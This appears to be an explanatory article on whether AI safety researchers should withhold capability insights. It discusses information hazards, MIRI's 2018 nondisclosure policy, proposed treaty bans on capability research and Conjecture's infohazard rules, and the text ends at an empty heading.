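# Safety researchers who withhold capability insights

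## What it means to hold back a capability insight

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of them also find capability insights, which are ideas that would help someone build more powerful AI, or build it sooner or more cheaply. A capability insight might be a faster way to train a neural network, an explanation of why an existing method works, or the knowledge that a neglected method works at large scale. Scientists normally publish what they find, but some safety researchers have kept capability insights to themselves because they fear that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2000, went furthest in 2018, when it decided to keep its results internal by default. Others in the field think researchers should publish almost everything.

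The question matters in December 2026 because AI systems now carry out long tasks as autonomous agents, and their abilities are still growing fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that developers use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work, and that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about 3 to 12 months.

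### How safety work produces capability insights

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. A model could be very capable and badly aligned, but work on one regularly contributes to the other, because finding out why a network fails often shows how to make it work better.

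Suppose an operator gives a language model a very long document that begins with an instruction never to reveal a certain password. Near the end of the document, the model reveals it. A safety researcher inspects the network's internal computations and finds that the part that retrieves information from earlier text works well only over distances that were common in training. Beyond that range, the opening words have almost no effect on the output. She changes how the network represents each word's position, and the model then follows the instruction. Her security fix also makes the model more capable. It summarises long reports better and makes fewer mistakes in large computer programs, because those tasks depend on the same part of the network.

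Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and give real examples. Some researchers treat modelling human preferences as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training a model on those preferences tends to make it smarter. Truthfulness has the same problem because it combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty, and a gain in accuracy is a gain in capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Researchers sometimes see the problem in their own results. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a safety-motivated paper on learning from human feedback, was published despite containing a warning that further improvements of this kind may bring capability gains and so hasten the risk the work was meant to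 reduce.

How serious the conflict looks depends on what a person means by alignment. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three uses of the word: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen social ills, and AI that does not take over. Reducing a model's false statements is simply alignment progress to someone who means reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent. Most arguments for withholding start from the worry about takeover.

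### Information hazards

The general vocabulary comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information can be hazardous and still well worth spreading, so calling an idea an information hazard does not settle what to do with it.

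People on AI forums shorten "information hazard" to "infohazard" and use it for the information itself. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the rulebook of the London AI start-up Conjecture, notes that people use the word both for information that harms whoever learns it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Some writers use "exfohazard" for information that harms people other than the one who learns it. Capability insights are exfohazards, since learning one does no particular harm to the learner.

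Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard fit AI closely. A development hazard is progress in some field that leads to new capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared developer can work them out. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that such a thing is possible helps anyone who wants to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when information is already public and pointing to it causes harm.

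Conjecture's policy lists presumptive hazards, beginning with code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. The list also covers attention hazards, since it includes letting outsiders learn that Conjecture has used, or is even interested in using, a published technique for that purpose. On this view, holding back a capability insight can mean not revealing which of other people's papers one thinks are good.

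### Four ways of holding back

A researcher with a worrying idea has several options, which differ a good deal in what they protect and in their drawbacks. Discussions of secrecy often treat them all as the single act of "not publishing".

A researcher can choose not to pursue an idea. Bostrom points out that people can respond to hazardous information without censorship, by investing less in discovering it. If nobody runs the experiment, very little can leak. But the researcher then never learns whether the idea works or whether it would have helped with safety.

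A researcher can pursue a capability insight without writing it up. She learns the result and can build later safety work on it, but no colleague can check it, so a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

Sharing the idea with a few people restores some of the criticism and help lost by withholding it. But more people could then pass it on, and someone has to choose whom to tell.

A researcher can also delay publication. Computer security has a norm of not publicising a vulnerability until there is a fix, which Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, includes in a guide to the literature on information hazards. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a capability insight usually has no fix to wait for. The researcher has to choose some other trigger for publishing, such as another group announcing the same insight.

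Researchers can combine these options or take partial measures, such as publishing a safety result without the part that would speed up training. Nonlinear's guide also stresses that a researcher can release a secret later but cannot take back a publication, which is a reason for caution when the danger is unclear. This supports pausing before publication more clearly than abandoning the research, because years of research not done are also hard to make up.

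### Ideas, trained models and trade secrets

Withholding an idea is different from withholding a trained model. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces using a great deal of computing power. A company can keep the weights private while publishing the full training method, or release the weights and keep the method private.

Releasing a model's weights and publishing an idea also carry different dangers. Once the weights are public, people who could never have built the model can misuse it immediately. An idea helps only people with the skill and computers to apply it, though it may help them with every model they build afterwards. A rival may also find the idea just by thinking about the same problem, but would have to pay for training to match the model.

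Withholding an insight for fear of catastrophe also differs from ordinary trade secrecy. Bostrom classifies the commercial risk separately as an intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm obtains one's intellectual property and gains a competitive advantage. A company that guards a training method for this reason wants to use the method itself, whereas a researcher who fears a catastrophe wants nobody to use it yet, perhaps not even her own employer.

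Outsiders can't easily tell whether an insight is being withheld for safety or for commercial advantage. A commenter on the forum post *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use* suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets", so that people who find the idea of dangerous knowledge absurd would take requests for secrecy seriously. A firm can just as easily present its commercial secrecy as caution. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company's private use of an idea is better evidence of its motive than its public statements.

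### Differential progress

Few people who work with modern AI systems can avoid capability insights altogether, so many of them judge their research by how much it advances safety relative to capability. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capability. On this view, a paper that adds a little to capability may be fine if it adds a lot to safety.

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea by comparing two models with a starting model, A. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety and the same on general capability. Model C scores higher on both. B is clearly an improvement, but C may just be more capable overall, and a more capable model could be safer or more dangerous. They therefore ask researchers to measure the effect on both the safety goal and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Their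 example is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs unlike those the model saw in training. It improves as ordinary models become more accurate, but some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

Measurement matters because a researcher who feels sure that her work is "mostly safety" may be wrong. *Safetywashing* (2024), which compares safety tests with general capability scores, reports that it is difficult to predict which safety tests are uncorrelated with capability.

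In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI rejected the ratio as a defence, using a toy calculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that equals people at almost all mental tasks. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them, because each depends on a long chain of thought. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. An insight that brings it two years closer leaves 24 years, and the project fails, even if the same insight completed all 900 of the parallel person-years.

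Soares thinks that real alignment work is short of this serial time, and that people who boast of producing two units of alignment work for each unit of capability work are mostly producing the parallel kind. Commenters under the post raised some good objections. One said that building AGI may also have serial and parallel parts, so a safety researcher who speeds up only the parallel part would hardly bring the date closer. Another asked for numbers, since almost everything a researcher does has some effect on the date and other effects may outweigh it. This second objection is hard to dismiss, because a shift of two years would ruin the toy project but a shift of two days would leave it intact.

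### The terms of the decision

The case for holding back a capability insight begins with the harm from faster capability progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this harm arises. When development speeds up, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers get less safety work done before the next level arrives. How much this harm counts against publishing an idea depends on the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later something happens because a researcher withheld the idea.

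If publishing an idea would bring a milestone *s* months closer, and others would find the idea themselves after *r* months, then withholding it delays the milestone by at most the smaller of *s* and *r*. As an invented example, suppose publication would bring the milestone six months closer, and there is a 70% chance that someone else finds the idea within a month and a 30% chance that this takes a year or more. The expected delay is at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months, and most of that comes from the less likely case.

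Against this stand the safety benefit of publishing and the cost of silence to the researcher. Withholding is worthwhile when

*h* × *d* > *b* + *c*

where *d* is the expected delay in months, *h* the harm avoided per month of delay, *b* the safety benefit that publication would have brought and *c* the researcher's own cost. Sharing with a few trusted people recovers part of *b*, at some risk to *d*. Nobody can measure these quantities well. The formula is mainly useful for locating disagreements.

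People disagree about how dangerous a typical insight is. Nonlinear's guide uses "potency" to mean the size of the effect information could have, and advises people not to worry when potency is low. Even the sign of *h* is debatable, because more intelligent models could avoid some failures as well as do more damage, as Hendrycks and Mazeika note.

Ideas also differ in how soon others will have them, which the guide calls "counterfactual rarity". The guide suggests controlling the information when an idea is potent and rare, and controlling what people do with it when the idea is potent and common. A mainstream idea will probably occur to several groups before long, while an odd one may not occur to anyone else for years. Experts easily misjudge how rare an idea is, because what is familiar to them can seem familiar to everybody.

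Someone has to judge whether an insight is too dangerous to publish. The finder knows the idea best but has a career interest in publishing it, and perhaps some vanity about its importance. Bostrom describes one possible response in which outsiders help decide, because scholars are very likely to favour their own field. He also describes the opposing response, a firm commitment to free inquiry, and does not choose between them. Outsiders can hardly assess a secret insight without being told it. Letting each person decide alone has another problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten people independently have the same insight, the one who thinks it least dangerous will publish it, and it will become public even if the other nine withhold it.

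Finally, people disagree about how much harm silence does. Conjecture, though secretive, describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them. Casper and Mindermann hold that companies and countries often have a common interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Nonlinear's guide lists these drawbacks of secrecy: slower progress, workers who cannot see how their piece fits the whole, and talented newcomers who stay away from a field that looks empty. Silence also hurts the researcher's own career, since years of unpublished work leave her with little to show potential employers or funders.

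## Keeping research internal by default: MIRI's policy of 2018

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish results unless they have a reason to withhold them. Nate Soares signed the announcement, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. He said he was only describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade every rational person in his position.

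Soares gave the usual reason for secrecy, that some of MIRI's ideas might turn out to be dangerous, but he put at least as much weight on the claims that outsiders would gain little from MIRI's unfinished work and that MIRI would work faster if it did not have to share it. If both claims are true, secrecy is worthwhile even if it never delays dangerous AI. The standard objection to withholding, that someone else may soon find the same idea, then hardly matters. But this argument depends heavily on the claim about speed.

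### Deconfusion

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. Much of it concerned embedded agency, the theory of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than that world and have to reason about themselves. In 2017 the institute started a second line of research, building software to test its intuitions. Soares described only the themes of this work. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation (searching for better and better solutions to a problem) that people could easily inspect and align. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Soares guessed that most outsiders would find the work of academic interest only.

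Both lines of research aimed at what MIRI called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Soares was a worse mathematician than they were, but by twenty he was no longer confused, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

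Soares thought that everyone, including MIRI, was still in the earlier state about alignment. Chess and Go programs seem unlikely to take over the world however much computing power they have, because they reason only about a board. A hunter-gatherer reasons about the real world, even one who believes that spirits fill the forest, but Soares could not say exactly what it would mean for a program to do the same.

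He feared that developers would reach AGI by trial and error without ever needing such definitions. Evolution produced human intelligence that way, and humans now use birth control to avoid the reproduction that evolution selected them for. A training process could likewise produce a powerful system with goals quite different from the ones its developers intended.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the announcement that she would find most of MIRI's efforts inane without the concept of deconfusion. The concept also matters to the secrecy policy because MIRI believed that deconfusion work has a long early stage in which the ideas help almost no one except the people who have them.

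### Haste, unfinished ideas and focus

MIRI saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. Writing papers takes time that they could spend on research. Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He also believed that some confusions clear up only after others have, so the work must be done in sequence. He later relied on the same belief in a calculation about research that takes 25 years no matter how many people join in. If he was right, nobody else could easily make up the months a MIRI researcher spent explaining things to outsiders.

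Haste is a good reason to write fewer papers but a weaker reason for secrecy, because posting rough notes takes little time. Donald Hobson made this point in a comment under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that dedicated readers would study even scraps, and that young people who did so could arrive at MIRI five years later having already thought along the right lines.

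Soares expected little good to come from sharing unfinished research. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism, guided by intuitions that he couldn't state exactly. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations that anyone with the training could use. Most scientists lost nothing by waiting for the equations instead of reading the notes, and Soares thought MIRI's research was still at a stage like Faraday's.

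His example from MIRI's own work was logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers do not use it, and he said they were never supposed to. It excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them, and he concluded that these readers weren't gaining much.

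He admitted that the policy would hurt the few outsiders working on the same confusions, and offered them little beyond an invitation to get in touch or apply for a job. One commenter, who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency, said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating insights MIRI already had.

The argument that MIRI's ideas were unfinished is also hard to reconcile with the fear that they were dangerous. If MIRI's notes are useless to nearly everyone, publishing them can hardly do much harm. Soares could reply that an idea with no use today may become useful in ten years. But safety researchers outside MIRI would have the same ten years to develop it. So the low value of early work supports secrecy only if MIRI was much more likely than anyone else to finish developing the ideas for safety. Soares does seem to have believed this. He thought that deconfusion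 tends to come from small communities and spreads quickly once the concepts are clear.

Soares's remaining practical reason was focus, which he did not consider a major factor by itself. Early scientific work often came from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they could develop a new way of seeing a problem without constantly translating it into current terms. Founders of start-ups have reported similar benefits from working in secret. Ben Pace, another commenter, found this convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the confidence he gained from working alone between 1945 and 1948. Grothendieck's example supports only a period of isolation, though, since he went on to publish an enormous amount.

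### Could a theory of alignment make AI more powerful?

Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its harmless results and withhold the dangerous ones. The first was interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds each number, so errors can build up without anyone noticing. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound instead. For the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it returns the bounds 1.37 and 1.45, and the true answer is certain to lie between them.

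Interval arithmetic was a new way of doing arithmetic, but it does not make computers faster, because each operation takes more work than in ordinary arithmetic. Its discoverers ran no risk of speeding up matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in training a neural network. If insights about alignment are like this, Soares wrote, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers build on them.

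He contrasted this with probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. Yet nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that does while hardly thinking about probability. If insights about alignment are like this, a purely conceptual result could become the basis of new AI methods years later, and it is far less clear that MIRI should publish it.

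Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a given insight would lead to, and he concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time. MIRI's own aims gave him some reason to worry. In its 2017 research, MIRI was looking for an optimisation method as broadly applicable as gradient descent. It didn't intend to make the method as fast or convenient as existing ones, but once the method was public, someone else could have tried.

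More than three centuries passed between the first mathematics of games of chance and networks that recognise cats, so the example of probability theory also suggests that such effects can arrive slowly. Soares conceded that the worry matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning (training large neural networks) was already close to AGI, MIRI's concepts would have no time to influence capability research, and most of their impact would come from applying them directly to deep learning systems. Many people at MIRI considered this plausible. But they disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

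Keeping research internal by default was a sensible precaution in 2018, when the arrival date of advanced AI was very uncertain. Eight years later, developers still train the most capable systems by gradient descent, and those systems have improved enormously. The future MIRI was guarding against, in which researchers have decades to develop its concepts into a new kind of AI, now looks much less likely.

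Before MIRI had a general rule, it worried about individual results. Salamon recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI did something similar with timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, which she considered an even more extreme case. It eventually released both.

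Soares accepted that some of the fears were silly in retrospect, and he used this as an argument for the policy. Previously, a researcher might feel she had to weigh the dangers of an idea before mentioning it to colleagues. With results internal by default, she could tell colleagues first, and MIRI needed to assess the danger only if someone wanted to publish. Most ideas come to nothing, so this would save much pointless worry.

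### Closed rooms

MIRI's most original reason was that the prospect of publication affects how researchers think. Several researchers, including Soares, reported that they flinched away from ideas if they had not yet thought through the implications for capability, which they usually hadn't because it took a lot of effort. Soares suspected that this habit cut them off from most of the deep ideas they were looking for.

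MIRI experimented with "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that an idea could be released only after a long, tiresome bureaucratic process and only with everyone's active support. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. David Manheim agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside. He recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

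The evidence for the benefit is thin. MIRI's researchers were describing how their thinking felt, and MIRI published no comparison of what they discovered in closed and open settings. Some of what they attributed to secrecy may also have come from the retreat. MIRI (2020) later noted that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and put much of this down to their novelty and short duration. Not everyone at the institute found secrecy liberating, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, later gave a much darker account of it.

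Even if confidential discussion helps people think, it does not require keeping results private by default forever. A team could talk in private for a month, then go through its notes and publish everything that seemed harmless. MIRI needed its other reasons to justify keeping results internal after the discussion ended.

### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares expected the policy to make MIRI's work harder in five ways:

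- Attracting and judging new researchers would be harder, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with people outside.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's latest insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
- Raising money would be harder, because donors could not see whether the work deserved support, as some of them later complained.
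- Privacy itself would take effort, in social friction as well as in logistics.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down others, but he thought MIRI would probably experience the other drawbacks in full. The same drawbacks had stopped MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and had decided to leave outreach to other organisations, so it thought it could accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

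Soares also saw some value in keeping options open. MIRI could later publish one result and share another only with a closed safety group it trusted, and by then it would know more about where each idea led. But he acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its work and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

Opinion on LessWrong was fairly sympathetic. Pace called the policy very bad for building a field of alignment research but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. John Maxwell cited a NASA practice in which three independent teams write the same software, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. He thought independent safety teams could protect against one another's blind spots in the same way. Secrecy keeps teams independent, but they catch one another's mistakes only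 if they eventually compare designs.

MIRI expected "a significant net speed-up" in its research. This was a bold forecast for a policy that cut off outside criticism, and MIRI supported it only with its early experience of closed work.

### What became of the closed programme

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some turned to other experiments and some tried to rescue the project.

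MIRI announced no plan to publish the failed work, so an outsider with a similar idea could not learn which approaches MIRI had tried or why they had disappointed, and might repeat them. MIRI did publish some research from other programmes, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing agents. But most of the research in those programmes was also internal by default, and MIRI warned that what it published was unrepresentative of the whole.

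This outcome is very weak evidence about whether secrecy was a good idea. Attempts to rebuild the foundations of a subject usually fail, whether or not the work is public, and there was no open version of the project for comparison. MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research had gone "far too slowly" in the wider field as well, where many researchers publish their work.

Secrecy may still have contributed. Outside readers might have spotted a flaw in the theory or a mistake in how MIRI was testing it, and would have had three years to do so. But if the problem was simply too hard, openness would probably have changed little except to let MIRI find that out sooner.

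The failure also doesn't show that secrecy protected anyone. MIRI may have found no capability insights, in which case it had nothing dangerous to hide. Or it may have found a few and kept them from people who would have made good use of them. Only people who have seen the research can judge, and even they would have to guess what others might have built from it.

The forecast of faster research looks somewhat worse in hindsight. But Soares's complaint in 2020 was that the work was too slow for its deadline, and it could still have been faster than it would have been in public. The failure itself is only weak evidence against MIRI's claim. To use invented numbers, suppose that an open version of the project had a 5% chance of success, and that secrecy doubled this to 10% if MIRI was right about its benefits. Failure was then 90% likely if MIRI was right and 95% likely if secrecy made no difference,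 so someone who started out 50% confident in MIRI's claim should still be about 49% confident after hearing of the failure.

During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quiet, fairly rural places, where they lived and worked in small groups. This was a rough test of whether seclusion helped them focus. They felt that they got feedback faster and ran experiments that bore more directly on the important questions. As a result, their largest change of direction was away from the 2017 research. Seclusion may have helped them abandon a failing project sooner, which is some progress. But their research had been just as secret in Berkeley, so the move could not show whether secrecy helped.

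The claim about speed therefore still rests, as it did in 2018, on the impressions of the people doing the work. This is a serious weakness in MIRI's case, because without the speed-up, the danger alone would have to be large enough to justify all five of the policy's drawbacks.

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. According to its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI started moving towards policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. By the end of that year, it believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI. The new strategy reversed an important premise of the 2018 policy, that MIRI should do research and leave persuasion to others.

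### From a private rule to a proposed law

MIRI's leaders still want people to withhold capability insights, but they now want governments to enforce this. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on publishing research that would make AI methods more powerful or more efficient. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of the book and quotes the passage in his *Book Review*, but he does not endorse the ban. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's remedies draconian.

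The ban on publication follows from the book's main proposal, to put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 for anyone outside the system. Such a limit works only while dangerous AI needs far more chips than that. If someone published a method that cut the necessary computing power to a tenth, eight unmonitored chips could do what previously took eighty. *Why a research ban?*, part of their online supplement to the book, argues that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to be much more intrusive and would fail sooner.

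They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they suggest that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They give no evidence for this figure, so it is best read as a guess. The general point is plausible, since few companies would pay for research they could neither publish nor legally use.

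The supplement also contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration while stressing that they are not experts in international law. *Article VIII* of the draft defines "Restricted Research", which includes any improvement to the methods of creating frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient. A new international agency would classify this research as controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned, which they would have to prevent. No country could fund, teach or publish banned research.

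The definition covers a good deal of safety work. It would include the work of a researcher who changed a network's design to stop it revealing passwords and thereby made it better at handling long documents. It would also include MIRI's own research from 2017 to 2020, because the draft restricts work on other kinds of AI as well as machine learning. Techniques that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as better-worded instructions, do not count as methods of creating a model.

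Each country would also have to penalise violations and set up a secure channel for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. Neither a safety researcher who stumbled on a capability insight nor her employer could then decide what to do with it. To check compliance, inspectors might interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The annotations suggest this is feasible because few people have the relevant skills. They cite David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

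When a single institute keeps an idea to itself, the delay lasts only until someone else publishes the same idea. A law or treaty would remove this great weakness of private secrecy by restricting others too. But it would also lose the most distinctive part of the 2018 case, which is that MIRI chose its own restrictions because it thought they would help its researchers think, and could drop them if they did not. People who disagree with MIRI about the danger would have no such choice, so the argument for a law or treaty has to rest almost entirely on the harm that publication would do.

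It is unclear whether such a law would survive in court. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 led to the doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. According to the annotations, the Supreme Court might have ruled on whether this doctrine violates freedom of speech after a magazine tried to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

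MIRI's Technical Governance Team has developed the idea further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. MIRI was still promoting the agreement in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026). In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

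Another paper from the team, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), covers how inspectors could detect banned research but leaves open which research to ban. Deciding what to ban may be the harder problem. In 2018 MIRI kept most of its results internal because its own researchers could not predict which results would lead to more powerful AI. An international agency would have to make the same prediction about other people's work.

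## Sharing only with trusted people

A researcher who finds a capability insight can share it with other people who work on alignment, provided they promise not to pass it on or use it to make AI more powerful. This is a compromise between publishing an idea and keeping it inside one institute, as MIRI did. The people who favour this approach mostly share MIRI's fear of faster progress, but they value exchanging ideas more than MIRI did in 2018.

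Conjecture, a London start-up, wrote unusually detailed rules for sharing insights only with trusted people. Its list of hazards includes showing an interest in other people's methods. Its chief executive was Connor Leahy, whom others had persuaded in 2019 to delay releasing his own version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture started work in March 2022 and published its policy that July. Conjecture was certain that some employees would come across capability insights during alignment research. It published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them and suggest improvements. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely, since each would know what the other could repeat and to whom.

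Conjecture's policy has three levels. Secret information can be shared only with named individuals, who may work elsewhere. Private information can be shared with looser groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at another safety organisation. Public information can be shared with anyone, though employees should still use some discretion. Conjecture told staff to avoid the private level where they could, because its boundaries were vague.

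These levels usually apply to whole projects or collections of code because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred, but this makes harmless details secret along with the dangerous ones. Each secret or private project has an access document listing who knows about it and which facts they have agreed to share more widely. On a secret project, the people listed may discuss everything else only with each other.

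Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", knew every secret. At the start of a project, he and its leader discussed what it covered, what people had already written down, who knew about it and who needed to know, and then chose a level of secrecy. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture wanted any project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start out secret.

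To bring in a new person, a member of a secret project first spoke to the project's leader and then told the other members, who could object. Leahy settled any disagreement. He could also veto a newcomer everyone else wanted, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information about that person.

Changing a project's level worked as follows:

- **Secret to private:** every member of the project and the coordinator had to agree.
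- **Private to public:** every member had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.
- **Private or public to secret:** the coordinator had to agree, and usually the project leader too. Conjecture advised care, because hiding something can draw attention to it.

In July 2022 Conjecture was still looking for the outside reviewers. It was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), apparently a later revision that kept the original date, has the same rule about outside approval but names no reviewers. It is unclear whether anyone ever became a reviewer.

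Conjecture's employees needed permission to tell outsiders that the company used, or was interested in, a published training technique. This was a heavy restriction, since it applied even to an employee who wanted a friend's advice on a well-known method.

Conjecture advised staff to talk instead of writing where possible, and to remember that a shared online document keeps deleted text in its version history. It also told them not to confide in romantic partners, because everyone on a project would then have to worry about everyone else's partner. In one imagined case, an employee at an informal gathering hears a stranger describe an idea close to a secret project, and may never meet this person again. Conjecture's advice was that the employee should say nothing about the project but could find out how far the stranger had got. This protects the secret, but it prevents the kind of conversation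 that sharing with trusted people is supposed to make possible.

Conjecture asked employees to sign nondisclosure agreements and said it would immediately fire anyone, including executives, who deliberately leaked a secret. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he decided. If Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide. Conjecture would not fire anyone for an honest mistake, except in egregious cases, because it wanted people to report mistakes quickly. Its main sanction against other organisations was to ruin their reputation, which it thought was enough in such a small field.

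One reader complained that this was more a description of a process than a policy. The policy gave five examples of presumptive hazards but did not explain how to tell whether a new idea was hazardous. The criticism is fair. Conjecture did tell staff they could discuss an idea openly if it helped alignment and was very unlikely to boost capability, but that likelihood is hard to estimate, and the policy left the judgment to project leaders and Leahy.

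### How quickly secrets leak

Conjecture restricted access to secrets even within the company because "trust does not scale". If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them keep it is *p*ⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. The figures below for 5 and 200 people use the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it | All 200 keep it |
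|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 13% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | below 0.1% |

For a group of 30 to have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, each member would have to be about 99.65% reliable. Few employers could pick out such people in advance, and Conjecture didn't expect to. It noted that most people cannot predict how well they will cope with secrecy. It also expected stressed or isolated employees to be more likely to talk, so it considered giving everyone on secret projects some non-secret work as well.

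The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. People in the same organisation often leak for the same reasons, such as a careless culture, so it is more likely that either nobody leaks or several people do. The formula also counts every disclosure as a failure, even a remark to a spouse who soon forgets it, but a leak is dangerous only if it reaches someone who understands the idea and has the means to use it. The length of time also matters, since a secret is much easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

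*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post, claims more pessimistically that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. If that is right, an insight shared with a trusted circle will eventually become public. But a delay may be good enough. If others would independently rediscover the insight in two years, the circle needs to keep it secret for only that long.

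### What became of the policy

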